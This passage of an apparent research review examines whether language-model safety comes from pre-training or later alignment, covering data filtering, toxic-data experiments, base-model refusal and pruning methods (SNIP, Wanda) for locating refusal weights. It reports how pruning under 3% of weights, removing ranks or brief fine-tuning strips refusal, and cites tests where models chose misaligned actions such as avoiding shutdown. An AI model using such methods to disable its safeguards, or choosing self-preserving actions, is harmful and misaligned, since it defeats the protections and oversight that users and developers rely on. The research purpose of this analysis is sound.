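Pooling the datasets is a poor description of training, because developers train models on one dataset after another and the latest has a large influence. Suppose that 20% of the responses to some request in the pre-training data are harmful, and that an alignment dataset a thousandth of the size contains only safe ones. The pooled probability of a harmful response is still 19.98%. On this account alignment would hardly work, yet a short round of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Under the theorem, the fit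 to both datasets also gets worse. Alignment would then wear off sooner than pre-training, which isn't the same as the model returning to its pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues also identify a weak point in their own work, the assumption that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses account for most of the total.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, though they leave a similar gap. In one set, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in three equal stages and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss also depends on how predictable the outputs are, and all the checkpoints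 had already had some fine-tuning, so this is only indirect evidence of a pull towards the pre-trained state.

In another set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers scored better at first, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the models that had seen fewer. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced safe and unsafe answers with positive and negative film reviews. The faster decline is hard to explain by the higher starting scores alone, because those models finished below the others.

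Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity increases with model size and the amount of pre-training data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and then more slowly. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern with more pre-training, based on checkpoints taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. But larger and longer-trained models may just learn faster from any new data. The last round of training taught the models the behaviour that was supposed to return, so these experiments can't separate recovery from new learning. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow elasticity through the whole of pre-training and alignment. Later work tends to leave out these reservations. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, cites the theory as a formal account of why aligned models revert towards their pre-training distribution.

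### Keeping knowledge out

A model that never learned the material makes a better comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless, because the researchers preferred to filter too much rather than too little.

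O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. They left out 405 questions that three other language models could answer correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version, in which the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed scores on general tests. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so the filtered models probably didn't score lower just because they were less used to the format.

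O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training. However, 300 million tokens is small next to the 550 billion used in the original training, and a determined group with good data could presumably train the models for longer.

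Training on harmless text is more informative about where the behaviour comes from. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Both kinds of model initially did badly on the biology questions. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia text wasn't about the filtered topics, so the models with circuit breaking can't have learned the answers from it. They must have kept knowledge from pre-training that circuit breaking had only made inaccessible. The work on elasticity lacks this comparison, which here supports the idea that what returns comes from pre-training.

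The filter removed facts but not the ability to use them, since the filtered models did well on questions when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The models also had no separate instruction tuning or preference training, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect an assistant's willingness to answer harmful requests.

### Filtering out harmful text

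Filtering out generally harmful text has been much less successful than filtering out particular facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated pre-training text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. After the same instruction and safety tuning, the models rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems. After this, the model pre-trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pre-trained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%.

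Rewriting the harmful text worked better than removing it. When Maini and colleagues added versions of less harmful passages, rewritten to explain the risks, the rate after mathematics training fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst material lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The rate was lowest, at 8.4%, when they also inserted a special marker into harmful passages during pre-training and had the model, while answering, avoid continuations likely to lead to the marker. When they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%.

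Maini and colleagues conclude that alignment is not unlearning, and the return of harmful answers after mathematics training supports this. That return is weaker evidence that the harmful text caused the behaviour. If it had, removing the text should have helped, but the filtered model was slightly worse. The classifier may have missed some harmful passages, but a model can probably also learn to comply with harmful requests from harmless text, since people on the web often answer whatever they are asked. The experiment does show that pre-training data affects how well later safety training lasts.

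The difference of five percentage points would be weak evidence alone, but a follow-up by an overlapping group supports the same conclusion. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of the same size on safe text and began adding the rewritten material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, and before any instruction tuning, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four, and those that started on rewritten material at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% worked best instead. The follow-up isn't fully independent evidence, because it reused Maini and colleagues' datasets.

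### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data on purpose. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried to draw out toxic text with prompts about minority groups (ToxiGen) and more general prompts (Real Toxicity Prompts), and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

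| Model | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| After SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| After DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

The first row is straightforward evidence that toxicity comes from pre-training, because the pre-trained model was more toxic when its data contained more toxic text. After DPO the order reversed, and the model trained on 4chan text was much less toxic than the other, which DPO had barely changed. Even the model trained without 4chan text had a toxicity of 41.40 before DPO, so a model can be toxic without an obviously toxic source in its data.

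Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how the model represents toxicity. A network with more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in has to let their directions overlap. For a concept *i* with direction *v_i* (a vector of length one), they define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means it coincides with one of them or points the opposite way. In a toy transformer with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained on very little toxic text can't suppress toxicity without disturbing other concepts. In the billion-weight models,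 linear probes on the attention heads detected toxic text slightly more accurately when pre-training had included 4chan. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that entanglement caused the difference after DPO.

Steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction during generation, gave the same pattern as DPO. With weak steering, the ToxiGen score was 36.30 for the model trained without 4chan text and 16.25 for the model trained with 10%. The benefit was greatest at around 10% and shrank at higher proportions.

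The benefit against jailbreaks was smaller and appeared only with steering. Without steering, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 80% of requests for the model trained with no 4chan text and 82% for the model trained with 10%. Strong steering reduced these figures to 46% and 38.5%, which made the model trained on 4chan text harder to attack than the other, but also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether the toxicity returns under further training. A model with a clear representation of toxicity might become toxic again quickly, so the lower score after DPO could be easier to undo as well as easier to achieve.

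### Missing knowledge and missing willingness

Filtering weapons-related biology out of the pre-training data kept that knowledge out of a model, and later training on harmless data did not restore it. Filtering out harmful text in general did not make models safer, and including toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first experiment concerned knowledge, while the others concerned "propensities", such as being abusive or attempting whatever a user asks. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work the facts out. A model can learn to comply with requests from almost any data, because compliance doesn't depend on particular facts.

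To test this, they tried several attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-weight models, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. This is what the hypothesis predicts. However, the biology models were four times as large and had no separate instruction tuning, so the two experiments differ in more than whether they concern knowledge or propensity. Nobody has yet filtered both kinds of text from the same model's training data and compared the results.

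A useful answer to a dangerous request takes both knowledge and willingness, so pruning could lower a harmfulness score by damaging either. Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities by pruning, which makes it more likely that a compact set of weights linked to harmful responses helps produce those responses rather than store the facts in them.

### Text about AI

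An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) partly conflicts with the idea that filtering works only for knowledge. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed about 9% of the data, which included most discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines. For two others, they kept this text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

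They then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI, where the misaligned one was tempting because, for example, it would let the AI avoid being shut down. Before any post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with extra stories of bad behaviour 51%, and the model with extra stories of good behaviour 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the figures were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. Here, filtering did reduce a harmful propensity. One possible reason is that text about how AI systems behave is a narrow topic, more like weapons-related biology than like compliance in general. Tice and colleagues also point out that the filtered model probably didn't know much about what makes the misaligned action tempting.

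The differences partly survived after all the models went through the same SFT and DPO. When a system prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. This resembles Li and colleagues' result for toxicity, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that a clearer concept of bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target.

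The good effects also survived further harmless training, although they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition because each model took about 20,000 GPU hours. Their test asked models to choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Their safety training mainly covered toxic or dangerous requests rather than the scenarios in the test, and more targeted training might have erased more of the difference.

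They found that the good examples didn't need to be there from the start. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the examples ran throughout pre-training, and 15.2% when the researchers added them only in the last 1%. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came to a different conclusion about values. They trained 3-billion-weight models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into about 10% of the documents. One model saw the comments throughout pre-training, and another saw the same comments only at the end. All the models then had the same SFT.

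Only early comments led to better choices in moral dilemmas that the training data had never targeted. The advantage over late comments was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger one. For resistance to jailbreaks, however, late comments worked at least as well as early ones, and both worked better than filtering. Early pre-training may therefore affect how a model weighs competing values more than it affects whether the model refuses harmful requests. The two studies are hard to compare, since most of Tice and colleagues' questions closely matched the added documents. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests the effect of late pre-training on refusal more directly. It gives otherwise matched models different text at the end of pre-training, then measures how much the same later training weakens the refusal they learned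 from SFT.

### Pre-trained models that already refuse

Safe behaviour can come from pre-training too. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three pre-trained models that had no chat training (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). On average, the models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, chat training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that already existed.

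The models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in their web data. The developers may also have cleaned the data or included instructions in it, and a commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 was trained on unfiltered web text. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data predates ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half of the requests, but more bluntly than a chatbot would, and sometimes by claiming not to understand. Chat training appeared to change its refusal mechanism more than those of the other two. However, LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, so the absence of chatbot text may not explain these differences.

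Refusal in these models also depends heavily on the prompt. In the discussion below the post, one commenter found that Pythia-12B, an open model with known training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, the model refused all of them, though in many cases by claiming incompetence. Another commenter noted that a pre-trained model would probably predict far fewer scruples for a henchman than for an assistant. A model that has learned to continue text by both kinds of character has learned both to refuse and to comply, and alignment training can make it safer by favouring refusal.

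## How a behaviour is traced to individual weights

To look for an unsafe subnetwork, researchers give each weight an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to harmful answers. The most direct method would be to set each weight to zero on its own and measure how much less likely the harmful answers become, but for a model with 7 billion weights, that means running the test examples 7 billion times. The two main shortcuts, SNIP and Wanda, come from research on making networks smaller by removing weights they can do without.

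### SNIP: a weight times its gradient

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put an imaginary switch on every weight, equal to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone. Flipping the switches one at a time is too slow, but a single forward and backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the loss changes as each switch begins to move. The network uses the product of the switch *c* and the weight *w*, so the chain rule, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out, gives

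$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\right|_{c=1} = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*w* is the change in the loss per unit increase in the weight. Multiplying it by *w* estimates the loss with the weight minus the loss without it. The estimate is first-order, so it assumes the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight goes to zero.

For harmful behaviour, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer after the request. Take a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −2.0. The signed score is 0.4 × −2.0 = −0.8, so zeroing the weight should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.8. The answer would then be e^−0.8, or about 0.45, times as likely as before, so the weight supports it. If the gradient were +2.0, the score would be +0.8, and zeroing the weight would make the answer about 2.2 times as likely. (Hardly any single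 weight in a large model has an effect this big.)

In SNIP, Lee and colleagues used the size of the score and ignored its sign, because they were pruning networks before training and wanted to keep any connection with a large effect in either direction so that training could adjust it. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also ignores the sign, taking the absolute value for each example before averaging. Suppose a weight scores −0.8 on half the examples and +0.8 on the other half. The average of the absolute values is 0.8, since the weight matters to every answer, whereas the signed average is 0, since removing the weight would not push the answers in a consistent direction.

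Orgad and colleagues keep the sign of each weight's score on harmful answers because they want only the weights whose removal makes such answers less likely. Without the sign, weights scoring −0.8 and +0.8 would rank equally, and pruning the second would make the model more harmful. In some of their stress tests, they use this effect to switch off refusal by pruning the weights with the most positive scores.

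For ordinary text, Orgad and colleagues use absolute values instead, because they consider the sign more sensitive to noise and its meaning less clear. A score of +0.5 on ordinary answers means that zeroing the weight should lower the loss by 0.5, but that estimate comes from a few hundred examples. A large score in either direction indicates that ordinary answers are sensitive to the weight, so they leave it alone. This is cautious, because protecting a weight unnecessarily makes the pruning a little less effective, while removing the wrong one could damage the model. They report that combining signed and absolute scores also gave the best trade-off in practice.

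### Wanda: a weight times its input

Wanda needs no gradient, only a forward pass. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, define the score as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Each matrix in a transformer receives a list of numbers for every token, and each position in the list is an input channel. The weight *W_ij* connects input channel *j* to output *i*. The norm ‖*X_j*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of channel *j* over all tokens in the calibration data, which is the sample of text researchers use to compute the scores.

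Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so removing the weight *W_ij* changes output *i* by *W_ij x_j* at every token. The Wanda score is the overall size of that change across the calibration data, and it is exact when only one weight is removed.

Sun and colleagues designed the Wanda score for large language models because a few channels in these models carry values about 100 times larger than usual. A weight of 0.1 on a channel with a norm of 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.4 on a channel with a norm of 2 scores 0.8. Pruning by size alone would remove the 0.1 weight first, although it contributes more to the output. After they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 46.9% when they chose the weights by size and to 54.2% when they used Wanda.

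Researchers compute the score on examples of the behaviour they want to study. Both Wei and colleagues and Si and colleagues count only the response tokens, because they are studying how the model produces its answer, not how it processes the prompt. Si and colleagues chose Wanda because it takes little compute, but it measures a weight's effect on one matrix's output, whereas SNIP estimates the effect on the final answer. A weight may greatly change a matrix's output in a way that has no effect on later layers. Wanda scores also have no sign, so they cannot distinguish a weight that promotes harmful answers from one that suppresses them. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found that SNIP did slightly better, and they used it for their main method.

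### The set difference

Weights that score highly for one behaviour are often important for everything the model does. When Wei and colleagues pruned the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat that scored highest on refusals, the model lost its safety behaviour entirely, but its average accuracy on ordinary tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Finding weights specific to refusals or to harmful answers therefore requires excluding those the model needs to write any text.

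Wei and colleagues do this by scoring every weight twice, on examples of the target behaviour and on ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. They take the top *q* per cent on the first list and remove from it any weight that is also in the top *p* per cent on the second:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{target}}(q) - S^{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

They rank the weights separately within each row of a matrix, so each weight considered for removal is compared only with others that feed the same output. Orgad and colleagues use the same set difference with harmful answers as the target. The invented example below uses their rule for signs. In it, *q* selects the two weights that most support harmful answers, and *p* protects the one weight that matters most to ordinary text.

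| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Signed score on harmful answers | Absolute score on ordinary text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −2.0 | −0.80 | 0.01 | Pruned |
| B | 0.50 | −1.8 | −0.90 | 0.70 | Protected |
| C | −0.30 | −2.0 | +0.60 | 0.02 | Kept, because it works against harmful answers |
| D | 0.02 | −1.0 | −0.02 | 0.01 | Kept, because its effect is small |

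The method spares a weight that ordinary answers need, even if that weight supports harmful answers more strongly than one the method removes. A pruned model may therefore keep many of the weights that harmful answers use, if other tasks also use them.

Orgad and colleagues choose the cut-offs *p* and *q* by trying many values on validation data. Of the settings that bring the StrongREJECT harmfulness score below 0.1, they choose the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. If no setting gets below 0.1, they choose the one with the lowest score among those that lose no more than a tenth of the accuracy. The resulting sets contain roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. These figures describe how much pruning was enough under that rule, and a different rule would give a different set.

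### The ratio of unsafe to safe scores

Si and colleagues protect ordinary ability in another way. They compute each weight's Wanda score on unsafe answers and divide it by its score on safe answers, adding a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A weight twice as active in unsafe answers should have a ratio of about 2, and one equally active in both should have a ratio of about 1.

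However, the size of the weight appears in both scores. Write *u_j* for the norm of input channel *j* over the tokens of the unsafe answers and *s_j* for its norm over those of the safe answers. The ratio is then

$$I_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\,u_j}{|W_{ij}|\,s_j + \epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{u_j}{s_j}$$

Apart from the small constant, the weight cancels, leaving a score that depends on the input channel *j* but not on the output *i*. All weights on the same input channel therefore get almost the same score, whatever their size or sign.

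Suppose a channel has a norm of 6 on unsafe answers and 3 on safe ones, and ε is 0.000001. A weight of 0.5 scores 1.999999 and a weight of 0.001 scores 1.9993. The second weight is 500 times smaller, but the two scores differ by only about 0.03%. The main effect of ε is to break ties in favour of larger weights. It also gives a score of zero to any weight pruned in an earlier round. Si and colleagues then standardise the scores within each matrix by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves their order within the matrix unchanged.

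Under the published formula, the method therefore selects input channels more than individual weights. Si and colleagues prune 10% of a matrix at a time. In the second MLP matrix of each layer, each input channel corresponds to one value vector, so pruning the top 10% of that matrix in Mistral-7B removes about 1,434 of its 14,336 value vectors almost entirely. In an output projection, it removes nearly all of the contribution from about 410 of the 4,096 input channels. Ranking the weights within each row would select the same channels, because a channel's score is nearly the same in every row.

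This derivation uses Wanda's original norm, with one value for each input channel. Si and colleagues print the formula differently, as a sum over tokens of the norm of each token's whole activation vector. As printed, that sum gives a single number for the entire matrix. The ratio would then be almost identical for every weight, leaving only the tie-breaking constant to select on. They probably ran the original version, since they describe their score as Wanda's with the prompt tokens left out, and the short program that Sun and colleagues published computes one norm per channel. But Si and colleagues' paper doesn't link to code that would show which version they ran.

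Selecting channels is reasonable. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) does so openly, comparing each input channel's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts to protect the parts that alignment depends on while pruning a model for speed. But selecting channels limits what Si and colleagues' results can show. If their pruning works, that is evidence that some channels are disproportionately active in unsafe answers and that the model can do without them, but not that the method has found the particular connections responsible.

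A ratio can also favour channels that hardly matter. A channel with a norm of 0.02 on unsafe answers and 0.001 on safe ones scores 20, while one with norms of 60 and 10 scores only 6, even though its norm on unsafe answers is 3,000 times larger. The set difference is less prone to this because it considers only weights with large scores on harmful answers. But a weight just outside the protected group can still be selected, even if it matters more to ordinary text than to harmful answers.

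A channel may be active in unsafe answers because it represents their topic rather than because it helps to write them. Wei and colleagues encountered a similar problem in Llama-2-7B-chat, where linear probes on more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet pruning the heads with the best probes removed less of the model's safety behaviour, for the same loss of ordinary accuracy, than pruning the weights chosen by set difference. Many heads contained information about harm without being specifically responsible for the refusals.

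### Errors in the estimates

SNIP uses the slope of the loss at a weight's present value to predict what happens when the weight moves all the way to zero. If *g* is the gradient and *h* the curvature (how fast the gradient itself changes), a better approximation is

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -wg + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 h$$

For the weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −2.0, a curvature of 5 would make the true increase in loss about 1.2 instead of 0.8, and a curvature of −5 would make it about 0.4. The error is worst when the gradient is zero. With a gradient of zero and a curvature of 20, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.6, but its SNIP score is zero. Some older pruning methods use the curvature for this reason, but calculating all the curvature terms is impractical for a large network.

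Both scores also assess each weight as if it were the only one removed. Suppose two weights of 0.5 and −0.5 feed the same output from two channels that always carry equal values. Removing either weight changes the output, and Wanda gives both a high score, but removing both changes nothing because their contributions cancel. The reverse problem arises when two parts of a network can do the same job. Removing one has little effect, so both score low, although the model needs at least one of them. Sun and colleagues derive Wanda from an older method by dropping the terms that describe how input channels vary together.

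Si and colleagues reduce this problem by recomputing the scores after each round of pruning. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* avoids gradient estimates by switching off each attention head during reasoning problems and measuring how much performance drops. This is practical because a model has far fewer heads than weights (Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads). But the method must still convert each head's score into scores for the weights inside it, so it gives direct evidence only about whole heads.

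These errors affect which weights a method selects more than they affect the final test. The test measures the pruned model's actual answers, so its result includes all the curvature and interactions. If harmful answers fall sharply and ordinary ability does not, pruning that set has the effect, even if the estimate used to select it was crude. A negative result is less informative, because researchers might have found an effective set with a better score.

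### The choice of examples

The scores also depend on the calibration data. Orgad and colleagues used 412 harmful requests with harmful answers and 412 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. For the ordinary instructions, 412 examples worked better than 128, and using more than 412 brought no meaningful improvement. They also got better results when they left out the markers that chat models use to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. They suspect that including the markers gives high scores to weights that process a conversation's format instead of its content.

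Si and colleagues found that their pruned model's unsafe rate varied with the length of the answers they used to compute the scores. The rate was 2.17% with 50-token answers, 5.33% with 25 tokens and 3.83% with 100. To choose varied examples, they sorted the answers into clusters by meaning and took one from each. The rate was 2.17% with 32 clusters and 7.00% with 256. The smaller differences could be chance, but the larger ones suggest that more examples do not necessarily make a better set.

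The source of the harmful answers affects what a signed score measures. Suppose they are a fair sample of the harmful answers that the model itself would give to a request, and let *P*(*H*) be the total probability of all such answers. The average gradient then simplifies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\in H}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_{y \in H} \frac{\pi(y)}{P(H)}\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \log P(H)$$

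In this case the score estimates how much a weight affects the chance of giving any harmful answer. It may therefore select weights that lead the model to comply, as well as weights it needs to write the answer. Orgad and colleagues took their harmful answers from a copy of the model with refusal switched off, so the formula applies to the extent that the original would write similar answers if it complied. They also test the pruned model with refusal switched off, which is a good check because weights that only affect whether the model refuses or complies should make little difference there.

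### General damage and matched controls

General damage to a model can also reduce harmful answers, and removing very few weights may be enough to cause that damage. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues on "super weights", single weights whose removal can ruin a model's general abilities. Pruning only a few weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the effect is limited to harmful behaviour.

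Si and colleagues' simplest method clearly damaged the model as a whole. When they pruned 3% of Mistral-7B's weights uniformly in a single pass, the unsafe rate fell from 22.8% to 11.2%, but the utility score also fell from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10. General damage can also make a model less safe. When Wei and colleagues pruned 10% of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights at random, its accuracy fell below 0.5 and its safety weakened noticeably.

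A simple random sample of weights would be a poor control because it would differ from the chosen set in too many ways. The chosen weights might be unusually large, for example, or concentrated in certain layers. Orgad and colleagues therefore use a matched random set. For each matrix in each layer, they sort the weights that their method pruned into 20 groups by size, then draw the same number of other weights at random from each size range. The two sets have the same number of weights in every matrix and nearly the same distribution of sizes.

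Pruning the matched sets had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary ability in any of the three models, under any of the attacks. This rules out the number of weights, their size and their distribution across matrices as explanations for the effect of pruning the chosen set. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because most individual weights in a large model matter very little, and a random sample this small would be unlikely to include a super weight. Pruning the chosen set left most ordinary abilities intact, which is better evidence against general damage.

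Orgad and colleagues also chose not to match the sets by row or neuron, because how the weights are distributed across rows and neurons is part of the pattern the scores are meant to find. A random set spreads its weights over many neurons, whereas the chosen set may concentrate them in a few. The control therefore can't show whether the effect comes from the individual weights or from disabling the neurons they belong to. A random set with the same number of weights per neuron would help separate the two.

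For the other control, Orgad and colleagues left the top-ranked weights in place and pruned the next group of about the same size. These weights also score highly, so the comparison is more demanding. Pruning them reduced harmful answers, but consistently less than pruning the top group. The two groups had similar effects when the only attack was to begin the model's answer for it, and the gap widened when the researchers also switched off refusal. The gap was modest in Llama-3.1-8B and large in both Qwen models. In Llama, pruning the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more.

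This result supports the ranking, because higher-scoring weights gave a larger reduction in harm for the same loss of ability. It also indicates that the weights' contribution to harmful answers declines gradually down the list, so the size of the unsafe subnetwork depends on the chosen cut-off.

### What a location can and cannot tell

Pruning different sets of weights can have similar effects on a model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues compared the set of weights they pruned to switch off refusal with a set chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, which prunes about 2,600 times as many. Pruning either set affected behaviour similarly, although pruning the larger one did somewhat more damage to general abilities. The two sets overlapped by only 0.02%.

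The 0.02% overlap may be less striking than it looks. Elsewhere, Orgad and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared weights by the number of distinct weights across both sets. If they did so here, a small set entirely inside one 2,600 times larger would score only about 0.04%, and a score of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set was in the larger one. If they instead counted the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger, the two sets are almost separate. Either way, most of the weights in the larger set are unnecessary for the effect.

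The weights a behaviour depends on are also not necessarily the ones that training must change to alter it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that scored highest for safety and then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusal. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the model complied with 91% of harmful requests, whether they had frozen none of its weights or 48% of them. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened refusal by changing the other weights.

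Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating where a language model stores a fact did not predict where editing its weights would change that fact most effectively. This is less of a problem for pruning experiments, in which researchers remove the weights they have located and observe the result. It matters more for other proposed uses of the location, such as restricting safety training to those weights or monitoring them for signs of harmful behaviour, each of which would need its own test.

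## Where refusal is located in the weights

A pruned model may give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more often or because it has become worse at writing them. The rate of harmful answers is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, multiplied by the share of its compliant answers that are harmful. If these shares are 20% and 90%, the model gives harmful answers to 18% of harmful requests. Pruning that halves either share lowers the rate to 9%. If someone then switches off refusal, so that the model always complies, the rate rises to 90% if pruning had only increased refusal, but to 45% if it had damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers.

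To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which parts of a model produce refusal and whether pruning has affected them. Most of the evidence comes from looking for the smallest change that makes an aligned model stop refusing.

### The separable part of refusal in Llama 2

In February 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that refusal in two Llama-2-chat models depends heavily on a small part of the weights. When they removed fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight version, it stopped refusing almost all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. Removing less than 1% was enough under attacks designed to get round refusal.

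They found that refusal was similarly concentrated in a small share of the ranks. A matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one direction to the output. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of these components that add up to it, which is at most 4,096 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks also made the model stop refusing most harmful requests.

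Both figures cover only the specialised part of refusal, because Wei and colleagues left intact the parts of the model needed for ordinary answers. When they removed the single component most important to refusals without that precaution, accuracy fell to 0.38.

Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so they measured how often the model failed to refuse, not the quality of its harmful answers. They also found that pruning the weights that mattered least to refusals made the model slightly more resistant to one type of attack. Those weights may have supported harmful answers, or removing them may have made refusal more likely. Counting refusal phrases can't distinguish between these explanations.

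Refusal was more separate from ordinary ability in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. In the MLPs, there was less overlap between the weights that scored highest on refusals and those that scored highest on ordinary answers, and the same was true of the ranks.

Freezing the refusal weights did not stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal, although it helped somewhat when the fine-tuning was very brief. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing mechanism, but did not trace them. Fine-tuning could also switch off the frozen weights by changing their inputs, as DPO did with the toxic value vectors in GPT-2.

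### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

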